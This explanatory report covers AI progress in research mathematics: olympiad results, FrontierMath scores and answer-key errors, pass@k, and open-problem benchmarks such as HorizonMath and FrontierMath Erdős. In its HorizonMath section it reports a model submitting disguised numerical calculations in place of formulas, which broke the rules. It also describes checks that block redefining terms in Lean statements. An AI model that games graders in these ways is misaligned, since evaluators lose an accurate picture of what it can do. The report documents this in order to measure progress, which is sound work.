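# How fast AI is advancing in research mathematics, and why progress differs between subfields

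## What counts as research mathematics, and three ways to measure progress on it

Research mathematics is the work of settling unsolved mathematical questions, usually by proof. For most of the computer age, computers did calculations and exhaustive searches while people supplied the ideas. That division broke down within about sixteen months. In July 2025 AI systems scored at gold-medal level in a contest for school students, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. AI made headway early in some subfields (branches of mathematics, such as combinatorics or topology) and late in others, and estimates of how fast it is advancing differ a good deal depending on what people count.

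The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems a year and gives gold medals to about 8% of contestants. In 2025 an experimental model from OpenAI and an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six, for 35 points out of 42. Both were reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions, while former medalists graded OpenAI's. The organizers certified Google's solutions but did not examine the system that produced them, as *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) acknowledges.

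### How research problems differ from contest problems

Liu compares contest mathematics to chess. Contests have a fixed syllabus, problems that are sure to have solutions, and a large archive of old problems to train on. An open problem, one to which nobody knows a complete solution when it is posed, lacks these assurances. The statement may be false, or true but beyond every method in the literature. It may even be undecidable, meaning that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it. The classic example is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets.

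A research question can itself be wrong, whereas an exam setter corrects faulty questions before candidates see them. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and machine-checked mathematics, mentions a project called MechGeo in which the AI first found counterexamples (objects that show a general statement to be false) to faulty formulations, and experts then had to repair the questions.

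Scale also matters, because research proofs run from a few pages to hundreds and one false step invalidates everything built on it. Partway through a proof, it is hard to tell whether a partial result is progress. Published papers help little with this because they record the finished argument and leave out the failed attempts. A model trained on them therefore gets few examples of how anyone found a proof.

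Calling a problem "open" also implies that the literature contains no solution, and people sometimes get this wrong. The site erdosproblems.com collects more than 1,000 questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Liu notes that one of them, number 397, turned out to have been on a 2012 test used to choose China's olympiad team.

Solving problems is only part of mathematical research. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians started First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished questions from their own research. Its first paper, *First Proof* (2026), divides research into choosing questions, developing new theories to approach them, and finding and proving answers. The project tests only the last because it is the easiest to measure. By June the organizers still had no concrete proposal for measuring how well AI invents conjectures or definitions (Abouzaid, Srivastava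 and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Nearly all evidence on the pace of AI mathematics therefore concerns proving and computing, and it probably overstates AI's progress most in subfields where new frameworks are the most valued work.

### The main subfields

Combinatorics is about counting and arranging finite things, such as networks, sets and points on a grid. Number theory is about whole numbers, especially primes, and about equations whose solutions must be whole numbers or fractions. Analysis deals with limits and continuous change, including the equations that describe waves and fluids. Algebraic geometry studies the shapes that polynomial equations define. Topology studies the properties that a shape keeps when it is stretched or bent without tearing. Theoretical computer science covers what computers can compute and how much time or memory they need, and its hardest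 theorems concern every possible algorithm.

Liu describes combinatorics as heavy on technique and without a single central theme. Low-dimensional topology relies heavily on geometric intuition, and some of its arguments are hard to write down rigorously. Liu thinks it is unclear whether skill in one area carries over to another, for people or for models.

Subfields overlap, which makes it harder to count progress in each one. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The question belongs to discrete geometry, a field close to combinatorics, but the construction came from algebraic number theory. Anyone counting results by subfield has to decide whether to classify such a result by its question or its method.

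### Answers, objects and proofs

Problems differ in what the solver must submit and how much work it takes to check. Some ask only for a final answer, which is a number or a formula. Anyone with the answer key can mark it in seconds, but a correct answer gets full marks even if it came from a lucky guess or a bad argument.

A checkable object needs no answer key. One example comes from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*: place as many points as possible on a grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. A short program can test every triple in a proposed arrangement. Such a program is a verifier, and a problem whose answer is hard to find but cheap for a computer to check has a generator–verifier gap. (The program confirms that the arrangement is legal. Showing that no larger one exists is another matter.)

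Most research problems require a proof, an argument that covers every case, often infinitely many. Experts have to check proofs written in ordinary prose, and those experts are scarce. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams says that AI can produce text that looks convincing but takes a long time to find errors in.

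Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, takes over part of this work. Its users build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems that covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a fair amount beyond. AI can now do some of the translation from ordinary mathematical text into Lean, a task known as autoformalization. When Lean accepts a proof, the exact formal statement follows from the axioms, but it may not be the statement mathematicians had in mind. Jiang and colleagues devote much of their survey to this problem and point out that a translation can compile, and even be provable, after its meaning has changed.

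### Three measures of pace

The simplest way to measure progress is to give successive models the same fixed set of problems and compare their success rates, meaning problems solved divided by problems attempted. The olympiad is a rough version of this, since its problems change each year, and it shows how easily such scores can mislead. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025 a model scored 35 points working from the official problems as written and finished within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. The seven-point gain reflects little of that improvement. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 points, the first perfect score by an AI (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Olympiad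 scores had then reached saturation, the point at which scores are so near the maximum that a test no longer separates one model from another.

A score should be reported with the number of attempts and the budget for each one, meaning the money, time or computation allowed. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries, so a pass@10 score is not comparable with a score from single tries. Test designers must also guard against contamination, which occurs when the text the model learned from contains a solution or much of one. The problems must be sound too, which is less common than it should be. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of five benchmarks written in Lean that found 398 machine-certified defects, including false statements and empty ones.

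Even a clean score is weak evidence of how a model will do on problems unlike those in the set. In April 2026, the best models scored below 10% on *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a test of research-level problems, when contest benchmarks were close to saturated. This gap was a good reason not to treat contest scores as a measure of research ability. The paper also concluded that research mathematics remained largely beyond AI, but that conclusion was out of date within months.

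A second approach is to count the open problems that AI solves over time. This is closer to what mathematicians care about, but much easier to misread. Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that most public evidence suffers from severe reporting bias. People announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the human help, the computing cost and the contamination.

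Two results show why it matters how many problems a system attempted. Liu reports that Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, autonomously solved four open Erdős problems in a study of 700, published in February 2026. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. OpenAI solved nearly sixty times as many problems as Aletheia, with a success rate about ten times as high. Neither ratio is a clean measure of speed, because the lists were different and the budgets presumably were too. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. A different selection of problems could easily account for the drop to 6%, since OpenAI's models are unlikely to have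 become worse.

A count also needs a search of earlier literature, expert review and a date. Within days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its manuscripts and repaired fourteen. Someone also has to judge how important each result is, because in a simple total a forgotten puzzle counts as much as a famous conjecture.

The third measure is the cost or time per result. First Proof supplies unusually good figures here, because its organizers run the systems themselves and publish the whole bill, failures included. In its October 2026 round First Proof (2026) tested, among others, OpenAI's model alone and ProofCouncil, a harness from an academic team. A harness is software that wraps a model, splits the problem into steps, checks the work and calls the model many times. Each round had ten problems:

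| System | Solved, June | Total cost | Cost per solved problem | Solved, October | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 | $3,200 | $457 | 9 | $1,888 | $210 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 | $117 | $23 | 7 | $36 | $5 |

Over about four months, the cost per solved problem fell by more than half in one case and by more than three quarters in the other. The problems were new each time, so some of the fall could be luck. The October problems were not obviously easier, since that round allowed proofs of up to 12 pages, compared with 8 in June. These costs exclude the thirty experts who met to grade the October solutions, and for many results checking is now the expensive part.

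Company figures are harder to use. OpenAI put the average for its October release at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation per result. If that average covers only the successes, and the 3,600 or so failures ran just as long, the figure including failures is over thirty hours per result. Averages can also hide very large differences between results. Jiang and colleagues report that for a result on the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once, which wrote 130 billion tokens of output (a token is about a word).

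### Four meanings of "reached"

When people say that AI has reached number theory or topology, they can mean quite different things. Four levels are worth keeping apart:

1. **Exam.** AI reliably solves the problems in graduate examinations on the subfield. The answers are known and the methods are in textbooks.
2. **Publishable result.** AI settles an open question with a proof that specialists would accept for a journal. First Proof's referees applied a similar standard in June, passing a solution if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.
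3. **Landmark problem.** AI solves a problem that specialists would have named beforehand as one of the most important in their subject.
4. **High success rate on a list fixed in advance.** Someone chooses the problems before any system runs, and AI solves most of them at a stated budget.

When AI helps produce a publishable result, it matters which parts of the work the AI did. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to prove that an optimization method from 1983 always converges, a result Ryu thought good enough for a top optimization journal. But ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, and Ryu had to pick out the correct pieces and feed them back.

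Whether a result counts as a landmark depends on exactly which statement it settles. Settling the unit-distance conjecture qualifies. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The Jacobian conjecture, about when a polynomial map can be reversed, is harder to classify. In July 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a counterexample, found with the company's model Claude, that disproves it in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is famous, but Liu notes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which the counterexample leaves open.

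Solving a landmark problem doesn't imply any particular success rate on the rest of the subfield, so the four levels are not a ladder. A landmark is a single problem, and a company may have picked it out of hundreds because it looked within reach. A list of problems fixed in advance avoids this kind of selection, but it has to be long enough. In First Proof's June round, no system made real progress on the one problem in metric geometry, while one system solved the one problem on random differential equations by a route that impressed the referees. One problem from each subject is almost no evidence about either. Telling a true success rate of 50% from one of 80% takes about twenty problems from the same subfield.

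## FrontierMath: scores on hard problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems that the research group Epoch AI has used to test language models since November 2024. The set is large enough for percentages to be meaningful, and most of its problems stay the same from one model to the next. At launch, no model solved more than 2% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest part. Some of that rise came from Epoch correcting a large share of the problems and giving models a bigger budget, rather than from better models.

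### How the test works

More than 60 mathematicians, including professors, olympiad question writers and Fields medalists, wrote the original problems (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for errors, ambiguity and difficulty. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve.

A program must be able to check every answer. The answer is often a whole number, but it can also be a matrix or a symbolic formula, and a script compares it with the author's own. Marking therefore takes almost no effort, and Epoch can run dozens of models many times. The drawback is that no problem can ask for a proof. An author who wants to test whether a model understands a theorem has to find a number that is very hard to compute without that theorem. To guard against lucky guesses, authors choose large numbers or complicated objects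 as answers, and reviewers check that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

Epoch sorts the problems into four tiers of difficulty. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), compares Tier 1 to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 to advanced graduate work, and Tier 3 to exploratory questions early in a doctorate. Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025. Professors and postdocs wrote most of its 50 problems. For each one, they did a few weeks of research in their own specialty and reduced the result to one checkable answer. Epoch thought at the time that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades.

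Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the results page for the current version, lists the rules for a standard run. A model can write and run Python code, with common mathematics libraries and a limit of 30 seconds per run. It can use up to one million tokens, including both what it reads and what it writes, and must answer once it has used 660,000. It submits a short program that returns the answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. The standard setup has no web search, but Epoch has allowed it when testing models by hand through their web apps, since the problems are not public and looking up papers is fair.

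### OpenAI's access to the problems

To limit contamination, Epoch has published only twelve problems, ten from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4, and it computes scores on the rest. But OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has seen far more than twelve. It has full ownership of 300 questions, according to the conflict-of-interest statement by Besiroglu and colleagues. *Thinking Machines* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's result with its o3 model drew controversy once this became known. Epoch and OpenAI replied that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems.

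Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI had access to by spring 2026: all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch withheld the rest. If access helped OpenAI's models, they should score higher on the problems OpenAI had, but on Tier 4 they scored lower. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 it did not have. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, 52% against 42%, though Epoch did not find either of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant.

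This is decent evidence only against large-scale leakage. Twenty problems are too few to reveal a small advantage, and the held-out ones may be easier. The check is even weaker for Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI has every problem statement and lacks only the solutions.

### The scores

The table gives leading scores, nearly all from runs that Epoch conducted or graded. The July 2025 figure comes from AI World, which reported that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 6.3%, or three of 48 problems. The September 2026 figure comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model.

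| Date | Model | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | first | under 2% | – |
| July 2025 | o4-mini | v1 | – | 6% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | v1 | 29% | – |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | v1 | – | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | v1 | 38% | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | v1 | – | 31% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | v1 | 50% | 38% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | v1 | – | 48% |
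| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | v2 | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | v2 | – | 97.6% |

Test conditions varied even within one version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out. With ten times the tokens, GPT-5's score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 25% to 29%. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that had no limit on tokens or model calls. Epoch's staff entered the problems themselves, so the system's developers never saw them. OpenAI tested Astra in-house and reported its best score at any effort setting.

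Tier 4 is also small. Version 2 has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. OpenAI reports 87.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 量子位 reports 90.2%, a difference of one problem. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 19% had a standard error of six points. The rise from 6% to 98% is far too large to be noise, but most of the records in between beat the previous one by only a few problems.

### The June 2026 revision

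When FrontierMath launched, a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Two more faults turned up in Tier 4 in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that they had cost several models points. The grading program for one problem had rejected correct answers, and the other problem had a mistake in its statement. Epoch also corrected a public sample problem that didn't ask what its author had intended. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed.

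量子位 reports that OpenAI, while running its own tests, found more errors in FrontierMath than it had expected. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 go through the problems, and mathematicians checked what the models flagged. On May 11, Epoch warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that about a third of the problems had fatal errors. On June 12 it released version 2, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4, leaving 338 problems, 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

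A wrong reference answer lowers the maximum score, because a model that solves the problem correctly gets no point. In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems needed repair or removal. If no correct solution to those 19 could have scored, a perfect model would have scored 62%. A model that could solve half of all sound problems would have scored 31% on the old version and 50% on the new one without improving. This is the extreme case, since a model can sometimes guess what an ambiguous question meant or make the same mistake as the problem's author.

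Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the ranking of models stayed much the same on version 2, while scores rose for all models. This is roughly what would happen if errors in the earlier version had lowered every model's score. Rankings from before June are therefore more trustworthy than the scores themselves. The table's 40-point rise on Tier 4 between May and June 2026 reflects both a stronger model and a better answer key. Separating the two effects would require scores for the same model on both versions.

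### What repeated attempts add

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro on the benchmark twice in October 2025, once by hand through the web app and once with its usual software. Each run solved six of the 48 problems (13%), but not the same six. Together they solved eight, so the model's pass@2 was 17%.

The overlap is informative. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on one try, its expected pass@k is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$ over all the problems. Had GPT-5 Pro had the same one-in-eight chance on every problem, two runs should have solved about eleven. Had it always solved the same problems, the total would have stayed at six. Eight is nearer to six, which suggests that the model could do a few problems fairly dependably and most of them hardly ever. (With numbers this small it is only a suggestion, and the two runs did not use identical tools.)

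Whether 13% or 17% is the better figure depends on what someone wants to do with the model. Epoch can pick out the correct answer among several attempts because it has an answer key. A mathematician working on an open problem may get ten different answers from ten attempts, with no way to choose between them unless wrong answers are easy to recognize. For work like that, the single-run score is a better guide to how the model will perform. Pass@k is more useful as an early sign of progress, because if a model solves a problem once in thirty tries, its successor may well solve it every time.

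For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 thirty-two times. One run solved 29% of the problems on average, four runs together solved 39%, and all thirty-two together solved 46%. The gain from doubling the number of runs shrank from 5.4 percentage points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the last. Earlier evidence from other tests had suggested that each doubling adds about the same amount, in which case enough runs would eventually solve every problem. Epoch then picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran it another hundred times on each, without solving any of them.

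Other models added fewer solved problems than one might hope. Across all of Epoch's runs, which included models from several developers, at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Most of these were solved in more than one group of runs. ChatGPT Agent was the exception, with 14 problems that no other model had solved, probably because it was the only system in the pool that could search the web. Epoch guessed that unlimited reruns of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would add 7 percentage points and reruns of everything else another 6, for a ceiling of 70%. It allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems, which left 20% that seemed beyond the models of the day.

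By spring 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% in a single run, and in June Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the corrected version. Neither score refutes the estimate, which concerned the models of October 2025, but the allowance for errors was much too small. Epoch eventually corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, or 43%. The remaining 57% equals the share that models had solved by October. This may be partly coincidence, since the two sets of problems need not match. But if the sets largely overlap, the models of 2025 had already solved most of the sound problems at least once. The flattening curves would then reflect errors in the answer key as much as any limit on the models, because more attempts don't help when the official answer is wrong.

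Epoch also proposed interpreting later gains by whether an earlier model had already solved the same problems. Higher scores on those problems show that a model has become more reliable, while solving problems that no model had solved before shows that it can do something new. Tier 4 scores rose for both reasons. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems in January 2026, including four that no earlier model had solved. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 that spring, including only one that no earlier model had solved, so nearly all of its advantage lay in reliability. The number of Tier 4 problems solved by at least one model rose from 3 at the launch to 9 in October 2025, 17 in January and 20 in spring. By September 2026, each problem in the tier had been solved by at least one model.

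### Correct answers without proofs

FrontierMath's safeguard against guessing stops blind guesses but not educated ones. Suppose a problem asks how many arrangements of some kind are possible with 1,000 pieces. A model can write a program to count the arrangements for up to 20 pieces, find a formula that fits, and use it to calculate the answer for 1,000. If the pattern holds, the model gets full credit even though it hasn't proved the formula, which would be the theorem in a research paper.

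Models sometimes reach the right answer without doing or justifying all the work a problem was meant to require. Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems at Marquette University, wrote two Tier 4 problems that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 solved by numerical shortcuts he had not intended. On the three problems that models had solved when Tier 4 opened, they also relied on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. The number theorist Ken Ono generally liked a solution to one of his problems but thought the written explanation lacked rigor. In another case, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Finding the right paper is a research skill, but not the one the author meant to test.

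*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions how far tests that check only the final answer measure reasoning, since a correct answer can come from memorization or pattern-matching. That seems too strong for FrontierMath. The low-dimensional topologist Joel Hass responded to a correct solution by suggesting a harder version of the same problem, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved that too. Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, said that Astra solved it with a method close to his own. Skipping the proof can also lead a model to a wrong answer. One problem's author suspected that models kept failing it because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. He had been forced to try in his own research, and had found that the truth was subtler.

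FrontierMath scores reflect mathematical ability, but they probably overstate the ability to prove things, and by different amounts in different subfields. The overstatement should be largest where models can experiment with small cases that are easy to compute, as in much of combinatorics and number theory. It should be smaller where even the simplest example takes a lot of theory to set up.

### What saturation does to the measure

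Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, when every problem in it had a correct solution from at least one model. A single model's score is a stricter standard, and Astra's was 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems, so even a much better model could solve at most one more.

Comparisons become unreliable well before that point. With 41 problems, a score near 90% has a standard error of about five points. In OpenAI's comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. That is a difference of about two problems, which is too small to show on its own that one model is better at mathematics. Comparisons are also unreliable at the bottom of the scale. When every model scored under 2%, as in November 2024, a model could have improved a great deal without gaining a point.

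Tier 4 therefore tracked progress for about fourteen months, and even then its scores were a distorted measure of speed. If most problems in a test are about equally hard, a modest improvement lets a model solve many more of them, so the score rises sharply. Near the maximum, the score levels off however fast the models are still improving. A trend line through the percentages includes both effects. Saturation still shows that by September 2026, the best models could find the answer to nearly any problem of this type, given tools and a million tokens.

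Four months earlier, in a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham of Epoch had argued that designers of new tests would have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only problems, short tasks, easy grading, and experts who still outperform the models. FrontierMath had started with all four. Epoch's newer tests, FrontierMath Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős, use questions that nobody had answered. Astra, which scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solved 2 of the 68 problems in the Erdős set.

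## Tests built from unsolved and unpublished problems

FrontierMath is easy to grade because its answers are already known, but a test made of open problems needs another way to recognize a correct solution. Test designers have tried choosing problems whose solutions a program can check, requiring a proof in Lean, and asking experts to read what the models write. Each method limits which problems the test can include, and each fails in a different way.

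Using unsolved problems takes extra work but has advantages. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a model can't reproduce a solution nobody has found, and that people ultimately want to know whether models can solve open problems. A fixed list also shows how many problems were attempted, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls a "denominator". Companies' announcements of successes usually lack this number.

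### Problems a program can check

Epoch started FrontierMath: Open Problems in early 2026 with 14 problems and had expanded it to 50 by the end of July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) reviews how notable they are. Epoch AI sorts them into four tiers:

- **Moderately Interesting:** the problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
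- **Solid Result:** a strong researcher would be happy to produce work of this caliber on a typical day, though few people outside the subfield would notice.
- **Major Advance:** the typical person in a broad area such as number theory would take the time to understand an outline of the solution.
- **Breakthrough:** the solution could be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

Each problem has its own verifier. One problem in the pilot was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form a finite group called the Mathieu group M23. A computer can quickly check a proposed polynomial, but Epoch AI judged that no known technique, including large-scale search, could find one. Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number. No program can test infinitely many cases, so the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers with no known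 construction that are too large for brute-force search. An algorithm that passes very likely works for every whole number, but passing doesn't prove that it does.

Epoch runs leading models four times on each problem. The models have Python, a command line and web search, and can write up to a million tokens per run. If the verifier accepts an answer, a mathematician must confirm it before Epoch counts it. Epoch then retires the problem because later models could look up the solution, so it reports no percentage scores. The benchmark records when AI first solves a problem of a given significance, but is little use for comparing two models.

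The main weakness is that a verifier program can confirm that a proposed object has the right properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. If none exists, or if the smallest one is too big to check, no model will ever solve the problem. Epoch estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that 10–40% of the set is unsolvable in this sense. A long run of failures may therefore be due as much to the choice of problems as to the models' limitations.

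Verifiers can also be faulty. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers were not reliable enough at recognizing correct solutions. One was to find a surface with a very large number of singular points. The other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that it can be undone by passing one strand through another once. Epoch had used the knot problem as its example of a Breakthrough when it launched the pilot. The problems people most want solved are the hardest to include, partly because a deep question rarely reduces to a property that a short program can test.

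In March 2026, two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got the benchmark's first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem concerned hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Will Brian and Paul Larson had conjectured the result in 2019 and had tried several times to prove it. Brian thought the solution could be published in a standard specialty journal. When Epoch ran the problem in its own setup, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and another version of GPT-5.4 all solved it at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 Pro therefore seems to have been first more because its users tried the problem first than because it had an advantage over other models.

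In July Epoch dropped this problem too, because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. The conjecture dates from 2019, so it does fail the ten-year requirement, although dropping it may look like changing the rules after a success.

How many problems AI has solved depends on such rulings. Epoch AI's change log lists four that AI solved or helped to solve. Two of them, Brian's and one that Epoch removed on March 5, fell short of its standard for significance. In August Epoch credited the third, the M23 polynomial, to humans, because one of the solvers said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. A day later it marked the fourth, a Hadamard matrix of order 668, as solved by AI. (A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places.) That ruling is provisional, because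 the team was three people and Claude. A strict count is therefore one. A looser count is higher, because in September Epoch added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and moved several problems to it.

HorizonMath relies on the same generator–verifier gap but takes far fewer resources to build. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the literature for candidate problems, which human experts then narrowed down. The set started with 101 problems and now has 113, including ten with known solutions for calibration. Most problems require a closed form, an exact formula for a constant that people can so far only compute numerically. Others require an object that beats a published record, or one that nobody has found.

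One problem gives an integral whose value is about 1.77425 and asks for a formula. GPT-5.4 Pro answered Γ(¼)²/(8√π) + Γ(¾)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The verifier computes the formula and the integral separately and requires them to agree to 20 decimal digits where that many are available. In this case they agreed to 140 digits. Such agreement is overwhelming evidence, but Wang and colleagues still call such answers strong conjectures until someone proves them.

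A more practical worry is that a model can submit a numerical calculation disguised as a formula, which will match the correct value to any number of digits. HorizonMath uses another language model to screen out such answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, run in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, gave ten answers that counted and 50 that had the right value but broke the rules. Without the screening, it would have scored about 60 out of 113. The result therefore depends heavily on the screening model, which sometimes accepts disguised calculations and sometimes rejects legitimate formulas.

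GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort, had the best score, solving 13 of the 113 problems (11.5%). Seven of the 13 were calibration problems. The other six came from the 103 unsolved problems, a success rate of just under 6%, and experts have checked all six. None belonged to the top level, which is reserved for problems whose solutions would be major breakthroughs. As with Epoch's set, some problems may have no solution. One asks for three Latin squares of order 10, each pair of them orthogonal, and nobody knows whether three such squares exist. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10-by-10 grid of ten symbols in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, and two are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every ordered pair of symbols exactly once.

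Both tests leave out most of mathematics, since most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. Epoch says its set leans toward combinatorics and number theory, and that AI may be especially well suited to such problems.

### Problems that need a Lean proof

If the model has to write its solution in Lean, the problem no longer needs a checkable object. It needs only a statement that someone can express in Lean. The model may prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair question. (In rare cases the axioms might settle it neither way.)

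FrontierMath Erdős tests AI on 68 unsolved conjectures. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs erdosproblems.com, picked them from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Bloom had earlier criticized the use of the whole site as a benchmark, because many of its problems are obscure and had simple solutions once somebody looked. For this list, Bloom wanted the most interesting and difficult problems, and a solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

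In each attempt, the model receives the conjecture as a Lean statement, together with Mathlib, a computer algebra system, Python and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It has no internet access and works alone until it has a proof or uses up $300 or 72 hours. A separate program called Comparator then checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement without extra axioms, and runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs. This blocks tricks such as redefining a word in the conjecture to make it trivially true.

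A Lean statement could still differ from the question Erdős asked. Fifty of the statements come from a library that Google DeepMind maintains and many people have worked on (*Formal Conjectures*, 2026). AI translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed them.

Epoch tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Every failed attempt ran out of budget.

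OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch tracked the cost of the runs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. The unsuccessful attempts actually cost $545–572 each. Epoch later excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. With a limit of about $550, that solution would have counted and Astra's score would have been 4%.

Epoch also made many further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different setups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that these are not benchmark scores, but they are the best public evidence of what repeated attempts achieve on problems of this difficulty. Across all attempts Astra solved five problems:

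| Problem | Conjecture, in outline | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of *n* positive whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405–$1,384 |
| 74 | A network can need infinitely many colors even if every finite piece is arbitrarily close to needing only two | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–$271 |
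| 126 | The sums of pairs from any *n* whole numbers involve many more than log *n* different primes | proved | 4 of 4 | $154–$249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
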